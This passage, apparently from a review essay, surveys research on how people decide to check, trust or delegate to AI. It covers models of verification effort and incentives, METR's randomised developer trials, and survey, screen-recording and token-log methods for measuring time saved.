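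In this model, AI helps even a person with correlation neglect if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if it is strong enough. When the agent knows two-thirds of the AI's sales, she should consult the AI only if its evidence is worth more than four sales. At high overlap, she never does better with the AI than the more accurate of the two would do alone. At any overlap above zero, a strong enough AI is more accurate alone than the pair, which raises the question of handing over the whole task. Amin and colleagues expect overlap to stay roughly the same as models improve, as long as the models draw on the same pool of information. If so, a newer model won't by itself solve the problem in a field where AI mostly repeats what experts know, although a much stronger one would help.

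The equation leaves out the interaction cost, which is connected to the penalty. The estate agent could shrink the penalty by finding out which sales the AI used, but that takes attention, and she may reasonably decide it isn't worth it. If the tool listed those sales next to the estimate, the correction would take much less attention.

### Do people weigh the cost of checking?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023, first released in 2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested whether people weigh the effort involved when they decide whether to engage with an AI's explanation. Across five online experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit and sometimes also showed its path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed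 it could see the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

The researchers first varied the size of the maze. On small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, a highlighted path made no difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes it reduced overreliance, since following the path was much less work than solving the maze. They found no reduction on medium mazes, although they had expected one. They had also expected people who enjoy hard thinking to respond differently to explanations on the largest mazes, but found no evidence of this.

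Explanations written as directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than a highlighted path and were no better than no explanation. When the AI's path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

In a fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the last experiment, participants chose between full pay, at most 10 cents, with only the AI's answer and lower pay with an explanation too. The researchers adjusted the lower amount until people were about indifferent between the two. People gave up about 19% more of their pay for a highlighted path than for written directions. They also gave up about 17 percentage points more for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one.

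The results for maze size and explanation format fit the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, but people may also notice a mistake more often when the display makes it obvious. The reward experiment is better evidence, because the mazes and explanations stayed the same and only the value of a right answer changed. All the explanations were unusually helpful, though. A real AI can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, and the mistake may not be as easy to see as a maze path that crosses a wall. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people who used a language model to label texts, participants who saw the model's explanations agreed with its labels more. The paper suggests that reading and verifying a written explanation took more effort than it seemed to be worth.

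Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn the idea into a rule. A person who wants the highest payoff accepts the AI's answer if

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort cost / (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

If the effort of deciding without AI is equivalent to a tenth of what is at stake, it makes sense for a person to accept an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. A bonus for independent work should offset this incentive. Researchers gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with AI advice, under three pay schemes with the same maximum payment.

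| Pay for a correct answer | Accepted AI advice outright | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it oneself when the AI is unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

People responded strongly to money, though some gamed the scheme. Under the uniform bonus, participants often chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer (45%, against 17% with ordinary pay). In some cases they probably agreed with the AI, but several participants said they did it for the bonus. The targeted bonus worked better, raising accuracy from 50% to 57% on images where people tend to beat the AI.

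The targeted bonus also increased mental load and slowed people down. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes under the targeted bonus and 16.3 under ordinary pay. The extra care made each answer slightly more reliable but produced fewer correct answers overall, so it was worthwhile only if wrong answers had serious consequences. Holstein and colleagues rewarded speed only with the chance to finish more images, but an employer with a queue of cases would have to consider the lost output.

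A smaller experiment contradicts the simple prediction about stakes. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was life-threatening and could earn a £4.50 bonus, while the other read that it was mild and could earn £1.50. With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis, as the theory predicts, but they were no more accurate and followed the AI's wrong advice more often.

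For the clerk with λ = 1, tripling the payoff would raise the belief at which she stops looking from 0.73 to 0.95. In the model, extra attention always brings extra information, but Johnson's participants may have looked longer without learning anything they could use. Johnson suggests that they found it hard to confirm their own judgment and gave in to the AI under pressure. Participants who were doing badly also had little to gain from one more correct diagnosis, because the bonus depended on overall accuracy and anyone in the high-stakes group who scored below 75% could expect to lose all of it.

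### Knowing what attention is worth

The main objection to these models is that people don't know what they give up or gain by giving a decision more attention. To follow the theory, the clerk would need to know how many invoices are faulty, what a mistake costs, and how much a closer look would tell her, all before she looks, and working this out also takes attention. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that effort and personal accuracy are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks. Amin and colleagues add that combining advice perfectly requires knowing when the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, which few people know.

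Defenders can reply that the model is a benchmark that describes the best anyone could do with limited attention. Amin and colleagues use a perfect reasoner this way, to measure how much people lose by combining information badly. A benchmark can also help choose a remedy. If a doctor stops investigating because it isn't worth her time, training her to distrust the AI will make her work harder without changing the reason she stopped. Cheaper tests or more time per patient might help. If she stops because she overestimates the AI, showing her its error rate may be enough.

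This reply works only if researchers can estimate λ independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Otherwise almost any amount of checking looks optimal, because anyone who rarely checks can be assigned a high λ. Researchers could estimate λ from how people behave at one level of pay and use it to predict what they will do at another. For instance, a clerk who stops at 73% certainty should go on to 88% if the payoff doubles. Vasconcelos and colleagues and Johnson tested only whether higher rewards or stakes changed behaviour in the expected direction, which is a much easier test to pass. In Johnson's study, only the prediction about time held.

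## Checking costs when AI does the work

When AI does a whole task, the person has to decide how hard to look for errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Lingxiao Huang, Wenyang Xiao and Nisheeth Vishnoi, models this decision. In the model, a worker bears most of the effort of checking, while her employer bears most of the damage from mistakes. Even though she has no biases and knows exactly how good the AI is, she can leave her employer worse off by using it.

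### What the worker chooses

The worker first chooses whether to do a task by hand or delegate it. If she works by hand, she succeeds with probability w, at a cost of H in time and effort. If she delegates, the AI is right with probability a. When it is wrong, she notices with probability D, the detection rate, and redoes the task by hand. So with delegation:

success = a + (1 − a) × D × w

cost = A + V + (1 − a) × D × H

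A is the cost of having the AI do the task, and V is the cost of checking. Unlike the break-even formula, this one accounts for missed errors.

Her second choice is how much effort, s, to put into checking, from 0 to 1. In the main example, checking costs V = s, and the detection rate is

D = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2 × skill × s)

With a checking skill of 1, the first half unit of effort finds 50% of the errors, and the next half unit finds only another 17%. Huang and colleagues also try other curves and get the same general pattern.

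The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, and her costs are subtracted in both cases. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30% of her costs. These numbers have no natural unit, and the researchers chose them to make the model's effects visible. The AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The AI costs nothing to run, while working by hand costs the worker 5 × (1 − execution efficiency). Faster workers have a higher efficiency, so their cost is lower.

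### A worker with an efficiency of 0.5

For this worker, a task costs 2.5 by hand. The formulas give the following payoffs, assuming that she checks as much as suits her:

| Workflow | Success | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegates, doesn't check | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates and checks, skill 0.3 | 71% | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Delegates and checks, skill 0.5 | 76% | 3.55 | 7.34 |
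| Delegates and checks, skill 1 | 80% | 4.03 | 8.48 |

Delegating without checking saves her 2.5 in effort but lowers her chance of success by ten percentage points. That drop is a loss of 1.4 to her, so she gains 1.1 overall. The same drop is a loss of 2.6 to the institution, and its share of the saved effort is only 0.75, so it loses 1.85 overall.

Redoing a failed task costs her 2.5 and gives her a 75% chance of success. That chance is worth 10.5, so finding an error is worth 8. Since 35% of the AI's answers are wrong, catching every error would be worth 2.8 per task. If her skill is below about 0.18, even the first bit of checking costs more than it brings her, so she doesn't check.

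At skill 1, she puts in 0.68 units of effort and catches about 58% of the errors. The institution gains about 1.7 compared with her working by hand. It would gain 2.2 if she put in the full unit, but the extra effort isn't worth it to her.

The institution breaks even at a skill of about 0.37, when she catches roughly three errors in ten. Between 0.18 and 0.37 she checks, but too little to make up for the AI's lower accuracy, so a manager who asked only whether she checks would miss the problem.

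### Why small differences in skill cause jumps

At an efficiency of 0.5, the worker's checking effort increases smoothly from zero once her skill passes 0.18. Sudden changes happen among faster workers, who have a serious alternative in working by hand. If a worker delegates a share of her tasks, her payoff is the average of the payoffs from delegating and working by hand, weighted by that share, so her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A small change in skill can make her switch from one to the other.

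One example is a worker with an efficiency of 0.8, whose payoff falls by only 1 when she does a task by hand. She does all her tasks by hand if her checking skill is 0.34, but at 0.36 she delegates them all and puts 0.76 units of effort into checking each one. Her own payoff rises only from 3.50 to 3.52, while the institution's falls from 7.20 to 7.05. Training her to check better would at first make her less useful to the institution, and would benefit it only once her skill passed about 0.39.

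Small differences in speed matter too. A worker who is so bad at checking AI output that she doesn't bother will delegate a task whenever doing it by hand would cost her more than 1.4, which happens when her efficiency is below 0.72. If two such workers have efficiencies of 0.71 and 0.73, only the slower one delegates. The institution gets 4.9 from her and 7.1 from the faster one, although they would be almost equally useful without AI.

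Huang and colleagues also set a minimum standard of 6.4 for the institution's payoff. A slow worker (efficiency 0.2) who checks well (skill 1) fails the standard without AI, at 6.3, but passes with AI, at 8.1. The worker with an efficiency of 0.5 passes when she does the work herself but fails if she delegates it to AI without checking. So AI can reverse the ranking of two employees without changing either one's ability.

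In practice, people often delegate part of their work. When the researchers add a cost that rises faster the more someone delegates, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and the jumps become gradual. Some workers still delegate more than is good for the institution.

### When there is no time to work by hand

A worker may prefer to do a task herself but not have the time. Huang and colleagues add a time budget, set at 0.6, that covers working by hand or checking the AI's work, but not redoing the tasks the AI fails.

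Without a time budget, a worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and a checking skill of 0.1 would work by hand, because her payoff would be 3.5, compared with 3.1 for delegating. But working by hand takes her 1 unit of time, which is more than the budget allows. Only workers with an efficiency of at least 0.88 can still do it. Checking isn't worthwhile for her either, because at her efficiency it requires a skill of at least 0.15. So she delegates without checking, and the institution's payoff drops from 7.2 to 4.9. She is worse off too, and more time would solve the problem, though her manager might conclude that she is careless.

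The budget also limits good checkers. The worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and a skill of 1 wants to spend 0.68 on checking but has only 0.6, so she catches 55% of the errors instead of 58%. The budget would be even tighter if it also had to cover redoing failed tasks, and people have little reason to look for errors they have no time to fix.

In this example, each task has its own deadline. If the budget covered a whole day's tasks, under the formula the faster worker could do 60% of them by hand and delegate the rest, and the institution would lose 0.9 per task instead of 2.3.

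### Better AI and weak checkers

Better AI can lower the quality of the work by leading people who check badly to stop working by hand. Suppose the same worker, with an efficiency of 0.8 and a skill of 0.1, has no time limit, and the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. Her payoff from delegating is now 3.8, compared with 3.5 from working by hand, so she delegates the task without checking it. The institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

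She switches to delegating without checking once the AI is right about 68% of the time, but the institution is better off only once it is right about 74% of the time. Her work gets worse with improvements between those two points and better with improvements beyond them. If a worker was already delegating without checking, every improvement benefits the institution because her AI makes fewer mistakes. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a similar effect in a model where better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a high-performing algorithm may lead to worse combined results than a weaker one.

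Overestimating the AI's accuracy does more harm than an actual improvement in it does. If this worker believes the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, she delegates, and the institution's payoff falls to 4.9. Her own payoff also falls, from 3.5 to 3.1. When people underestimate the AI, more of them work by hand, which avoids some bad delegation but also wastes some of the AI's benefit.

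People who do check respond to better AI partly by checking less. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it means losing 600 minutes later. A user who knows the AI's error rate and minimises total time will check only when that rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors missed, as a share of all drafts |
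|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.50% |

A better AI makes this user faster, but the finished work doesn't improve until she stops checking. The exact result depends on Lijo's detection curve, in which each extra minute of checking finds the same share of the remaining errors. With the curve that Huang and colleagues use, the finished work does improve, but by much less than the AI does. When the AI's error rate falls from 35% to 20%, the share of tasks in which the worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and a skill of 1 misses errors falls from 14.8% to 11.2%.

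In Lijo's model, someone who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold looks very efficient. If 10% of drafts contain an error, she saves about 12 minutes on each draft but misses ten times as many errors, and dealing with those later makes the average draft take 33 minutes longer than it should. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only seven minutes. Lijo tested the prediction about overtrust on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer was told that 3% of the drafts were wrong, but 30% actually were, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of reports. It missed none when told the true rate.

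### Paying people to check

The worker checks too little because she has less at stake than the institution. The institution could give her a larger share of the benefit, but this is worthwhile only if it changes her behaviour enough. Huang and colleagues consider moving one unit of the reward for success from the institution to the worker. For the worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and a skill of 1, the institution gives up 0.81 per task on average and gains only about 0.10 from her extra care. But a worker with an efficiency of 0.71 and a skill of 0.1 goes back to working by hand, which raises the institution's payoff from 4.9 to 6.3.

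Paying workers for good results also becomes more expensive as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI is right 99% of the time, a worker who approves everything without reading it also gets 99% of the rewards for correct work. A firm may reasonably choose to use less AI, accept some failures, or even buy a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

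In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that every payment rule based only on accuracy has this problem if pay can't be negative. More complicated rules may slow the increase, but the necessary pay still grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. They propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for correcting them. The next table shows what it takes to make a worker catch half of the AI's errors in their simplest example, where the detection rate equals the worker's effort and the cost of effort is half its square.

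| AI's error rate | Pay per correct answer, without planted errors | Average bonus per task, with errors planted in 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.25 |

The bonus is 10 for each planted error the worker corrects. It costs the same whatever the AI's error rate, because the firm decides how many errors to plant. The scheme works only if the planted errors look like the AI's real ones, since otherwise people can learn to look for the planted kind and ignore the rest. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes that somebody has already corrected, if the firm has enough of them. Each planted error also takes time the worker could have spent on a real task.

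An institution that can observe checking could reward the effort directly. Huang and colleagues try a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, given only when the worker delegates. At an efficiency of 0.5 and a skill of 0.3, the worker's detection rate rises from 23% to 31%, and the institution's loss compared with working by hand shrinks from 0.50 to 0.19, including the reward. At a skill of 0.1 nothing changes, because she would start checking only if the reward exceeded 0.44.

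The same reward can also lead people to delegate work they would otherwise do by hand. One such worker, with an efficiency of 0.8 and a skill of 0.3, is slightly better off delegating and checking when the reward is offered. The institution pays her 0.19 for checking and ends up 0.32 worse off than if it had offered nothing. Across all workers in the example, the reward narrows the range of abilities for which AI lowers quality, but an institution would do better to offer it only where people already delegate.

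Real checking is also hard to observe. An employer can record how long a document stays open or whether somebody ticked a box, but both are easy to fake. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) warns that checking can become a ritual, and that people can game a checklist that asks them to justify each answer in a paragraph. It recommends relying instead on evidence such as the log of a test that someone ran. Rewarding such evidence may be practical for software, but much office work has no equivalent test.

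### Learning, fatigue and several reviewers

The model covers one worker and one task, so her skills never change. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), a companion paper by two of the same researchers, drops this assumption. In its model, people gain skill by working independently and lose it by delegating, and they delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them. Over time, everyone ends up either highly skilled and working alone, or unskilled and delegating everything.

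Which of these happens depends on where a person starts. Suppose a worker and the AI both have a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the paper's default settings, she keeps her skill if she starts by delegating less than a third of her tasks, and loses it if she starts with more. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead, the limit is at most one task in nine. Someone who starts by delegating a quarter of her work would therefore become an expert with the weaker AI but lose her skill with the stronger one. These extremes come from the model's simple assumptions, and the researchers did not fit the model to data. It still suggests that an employer who measures only this month's output could miss a growing loss of skill, which would matter more if people need to practise a task to be able to check it.

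Reliance on AI changes over time in real workplaces. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI tool to find blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the tool reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned when to trust the tool or become less careful, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which.

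Fatigue can lower checking skill within a single day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that tired or overloaded reviewers skip some outputs or check them less thoroughly. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people's accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% in their first ten judgments to 60.9% in judgments 21 to 30. That analysis was exploratory, and spotting fake news is different from checking one's own AI-assisted work. But even a modest decline could matter, because for a worker with an efficiency of 0.5, a drop in checking skill from 0.4 in the morning to 0.3 in the afternoon turns the institution's gain of 0.14 per task into a loss of 0.50.

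A second reviewer helps less than simple arithmetic implies. If two people each catch 40% of errors independently, together they catch 64%. If they tend to notice the same errors, they catch fewer. Each also has less reason to look carefully when the other might find the problem. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) compares this to students who share a grade and leave the effort to one another. In Huang and colleagues' example, a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and a skill of 0.25 checks a little when alone and catches 15% of the errors. If she knows that a colleague will catch 40%, she stops checking, and the pair catch 40% instead of the 49% they would catch if she continued.

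### One radiologist's data

To show how the model could use real records, Huang and colleagues take one clinician's data from an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. A reading counts as a success only if it matches the experts on all 14 conditions. After the researchers removed unusually quick or slow cases and a few others, 38 remained.

| | Success | Time per case |
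|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 44.7% | 172.5 s |
| AI alone | 36.8% | treated as zero |
| Clinician with AI | 39.5% | 116.8 s |

The 116.8 seconds is an adjusted time, and the clinician actually took longer with AI than without it. The researchers assumed that much of the time with AI went to reading its output and entering answers, so they subtracted 172.5 seconds multiplied by the share of cases in which the clinician's answer matched the AI's. But reading the output is part of the time it takes to use AI. Leaving it out makes a slowdown look like a saving of almost a third, so the result appears to fit the model's pattern of faster but worse work.

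The success rates correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases out of 38. From the one extra success the clinician had over the AI alone, the researchers estimate a detection rate of 9.3%. Assuming that the clinician chose the best amount of checking, they then infer that the clinician values a success over a failure at 4,646 seconds of work. With these values, the model implies that the clinician should have worked by hand. The experiment can't confirm that, because it gave the clinician no choice about using the AI.

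Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to turn data into parameters, not as a test of the model. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which reports the full experiment, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The model's main assumption is that the worker accepts the AI's answer unless she finds an error in it, but these radiologists had their own opinion of the X-ray and sometimes overruled an AI that was right. Huang and colleagues left such cases, 4.9% of the total, out of their calculation. The model therefore suits work that people hand over to AI, such as drafting a report or writing code, better than reading an X-ray with AI advice.

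## Measuring the time people spend on AI output

To use the break-even formula, researchers need to know how long a person spends asking, checking and redoing, and how long the job would have taken without AI. They can time the work done with AI, but they can't observe how long the same person would have taken on the same task without it, so they have to infer that from other tasks, other people or someone's judgment.

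| Method | What it measures well | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | The average difference AI makes to the time a set of tasks takes | The people and tasks that benefit most from AI may stay out of the trial |
| Activity log | Many people over long periods, at little cost | Silent reading leaves no trace, and the log contains no time by hand |
| Screen recording | How time divides between asking, waiting and checking | Labelling is slow, and a still screen could mean thought or a coffee break |
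| Self-report | Effort, and work that no system records | People misjudge how much time they saved |

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on a large open-source project. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. If they could, they were free to use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them by the hour, at $150, because a bonus for each finished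 task might have led them to split tasks up or lower their standards.

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and a task took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted larger cuts, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers.

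The raw averages differed by 34%, but the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the developers' own forecasts:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

Here the variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was about 0.17, and e^0.17 is roughly 1.19, which gives the 19%.

The developers reported all these times themselves. When the researchers used the length of the screen recordings instead, they found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the self-reported times for the same tasks. So the developers knew how long they had worked, but misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. With a slowdown of 19%, a task that takes 60 minutes without AI takes 71 with it, and a developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time must believe the task would have taken 89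 minutes without it.

Counting lines of code could have reversed the trial's result. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, although that difference may be due to chance.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects very well. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code, and depended on unwritten knowledge. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on familiar kinds of task and disappeared on tasks where developers had forecast the largest savings. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the trial with an earlier one in which freelance programmers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. That task was small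 and self-contained, and the programmers didn't have years of project knowledge to draw on.

The 19% figure comes from 16 experts using early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about the coding agents of late 2026. The gap between what developers believed and what happened will probably last longer, because it depends on people's judgment rather than model quality.

### What the screen recordings add

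The researchers also had 143 hours of the developers' screen recordings labelled by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. After they removed faulty recordings, 74 tasks remained. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reading the AI's output. They were also idle a little more often. Checking and cleaning up the output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

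If these shares held for every task, 9 of the 71 minutes in the example above were spent checking and waiting. Those 9 minutes would be a small addition if the AI had taken over much of the job, but the other 62, which include writing prompts, are slightly more than the whole job took by hand.

Recordings also show whether people in a trial used AI. Developers used no AI in 16.4% of the recordings where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 where it wasn't. The trial therefore measured the effect of allowing AI, which probably understates the effect of using it.

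The labelled sample leans towards short tasks because the labellers started with the shortest videos. A recording also can't show what someone is thinking about. Mozannar and colleagues avoided this problem by asking programmers to label their own sessions, and found that a much larger share of time, 22.4%, went to thinking about and checking suggestions. The difference may be partly due to the self-labelling, but their programmers also used a different tool.

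### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using agents. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results from more than 800 tasks in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warn readers not to rely on them.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was available | Confidence interval |
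|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the same people | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new people | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The researchers think AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but they call their data very weak evidence of how much.

The problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction.

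Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 60 minutes by hand and 55 with AI, and two take 300 minutes by hand and 60 with AI. AI cuts the total from 1,080 minutes to 560, a saving of 48%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 8%. Randomising the remaining tasks doesn't correct this, because the long ones were removed before assignment. The researchers therefore think their figures probably understate the true effect.

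METR also found that some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and then couldn't say how long either task had taken. Giving each developer AI for all their tasks or for none would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the comparison would be less precise.

A newer design gives everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active human time to make a program for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Because everyone uses AI on the same task, participants can't hold back tasks they would rather not do by hand. But the pilot covers a single task, and it measures how much more useful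 one model is than another. Researchers could chain such comparisons together to estimate the total benefit of AI, but at least one comparison would have to be with people working without AI.

### Felt savings and measured savings

People other than professional programmers also misjudge AI's effect on their time. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three online studies with 2,691 participants and 24 small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. Half of the tasks were easy and the rest were harder versions of them, but people could do all of them by hand in under five minutes.

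In the main study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI. Another 1,001 did the tasks, alone or with a chat window running GPT-4o. The researchers left out wrong or careless answers.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| Working with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Time saved | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |

People estimated almost correctly how long they would take working alone, but working with AI took twice as long as they expected. The saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance, and on the easy versions, AI made people ten seconds slower. They spent 48.7 seconds on the prompt and 37.6 on the response, although they copied 41% of the prompts from the instructions. People may underestimate the time with AI because they picture the answer appearing and forget the typing and reading.

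They also overestimated how much mental effort AI would save, but for a different reason. They correctly predicted the effort of using AI but expected working alone to be harder than it was.

In another of the studies, participants predicted they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, but a separate group who had the choice used it for 47%. On the easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. In the last study, people who had to do two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, while people who had first worked alone chose it for 27.7%. Those who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, so a little experience had made their judgment worse, at least within one session.

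The participants in the main study had to send at least one prompt, so some used AI when they normally wouldn't have. They also had no particular reason to hurry. The tasks took only a minute or two, so typing a request was a large part of the work, and the saving should be greater on longer tasks. METR's developers misjudged how long two-hour tasks take by hand, while these participants misjudged how long very short tasks take with AI. So a researcher can probably ask people how long a short, familiar task takes by hand, but should time the AI-assisted version.

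People have to make harder judgments in workplace surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. But their median estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Both results can be true. A person might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, a tenfold speedup, but gain nothing because the dashboard is worth only an hour of their time.

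Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR was able to look at the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

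Surveys are more useful for showing which kinds of work have grown. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, 69% of respondents felt they spent less time on development overall, and by the second survey 82% felt they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of the six tasks surveyed where the average answer didn't lean towards less time.

Surveys can also record the time that AI tools take from people other than their users. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Technical staff who used coding agents typically reported saving ten hours in the past week. But 55% of the company's respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. The question about time saved didn't cover those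 hours.

It also did not cover fatigue. Of the technical staff who used agents, 31% said agents increased their mental load and 51% said agents reduced it. Their answers were almost unrelated to the hours they reported saving. One respondent said, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

### Activity logs and tokens

A log takes little effort to collect and doesn't depend on memory. METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that seven staff members produced in January. It measured the time each person spent with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message, counting each window once even if they were running several agents. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful work by hand. By this measure, AI made the seven people between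 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these tasks.

The windows measure checking time poorly. Suppose a developer sends an instruction at 10:01, reads the result from 10:20 to 10:45, and replies at 10:46. She has worked for about 27 minutes, but the method counts 20 because only two ten-minute windows contain a message. It would also count 20 minutes for a developer who sent the same two messages without reading the result.

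METR treats the estimated savings as a soft upper limit. GPT-5's estimates of how long the work would take by hand were usually higher than people's estimates for the same sessions. The logs also include work that nobody would have done without AI. In a small sample from one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand. The logs also leave out the rest of the day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets through 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, 2.5 times as much as before.

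Companies can get usage data even more easily from their AI bills. AI providers charge by the token, a chunk of text usually shorter than a word. Agarwal and colleagues compared five weeks of token use by 404 JetBrains engineers with their commits, which are saved changes to a program. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users. Most of these tokens were earlier text that the agent sent back to the model at every step, so the bill doesn't show how much a person wrote or read. It also leaves out the engineers' time, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as the larger cost.

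*From Task Success to Productive Success* uses tokens more carefully, to estimate the effort of a conversation:

interaction cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × AI's tokens

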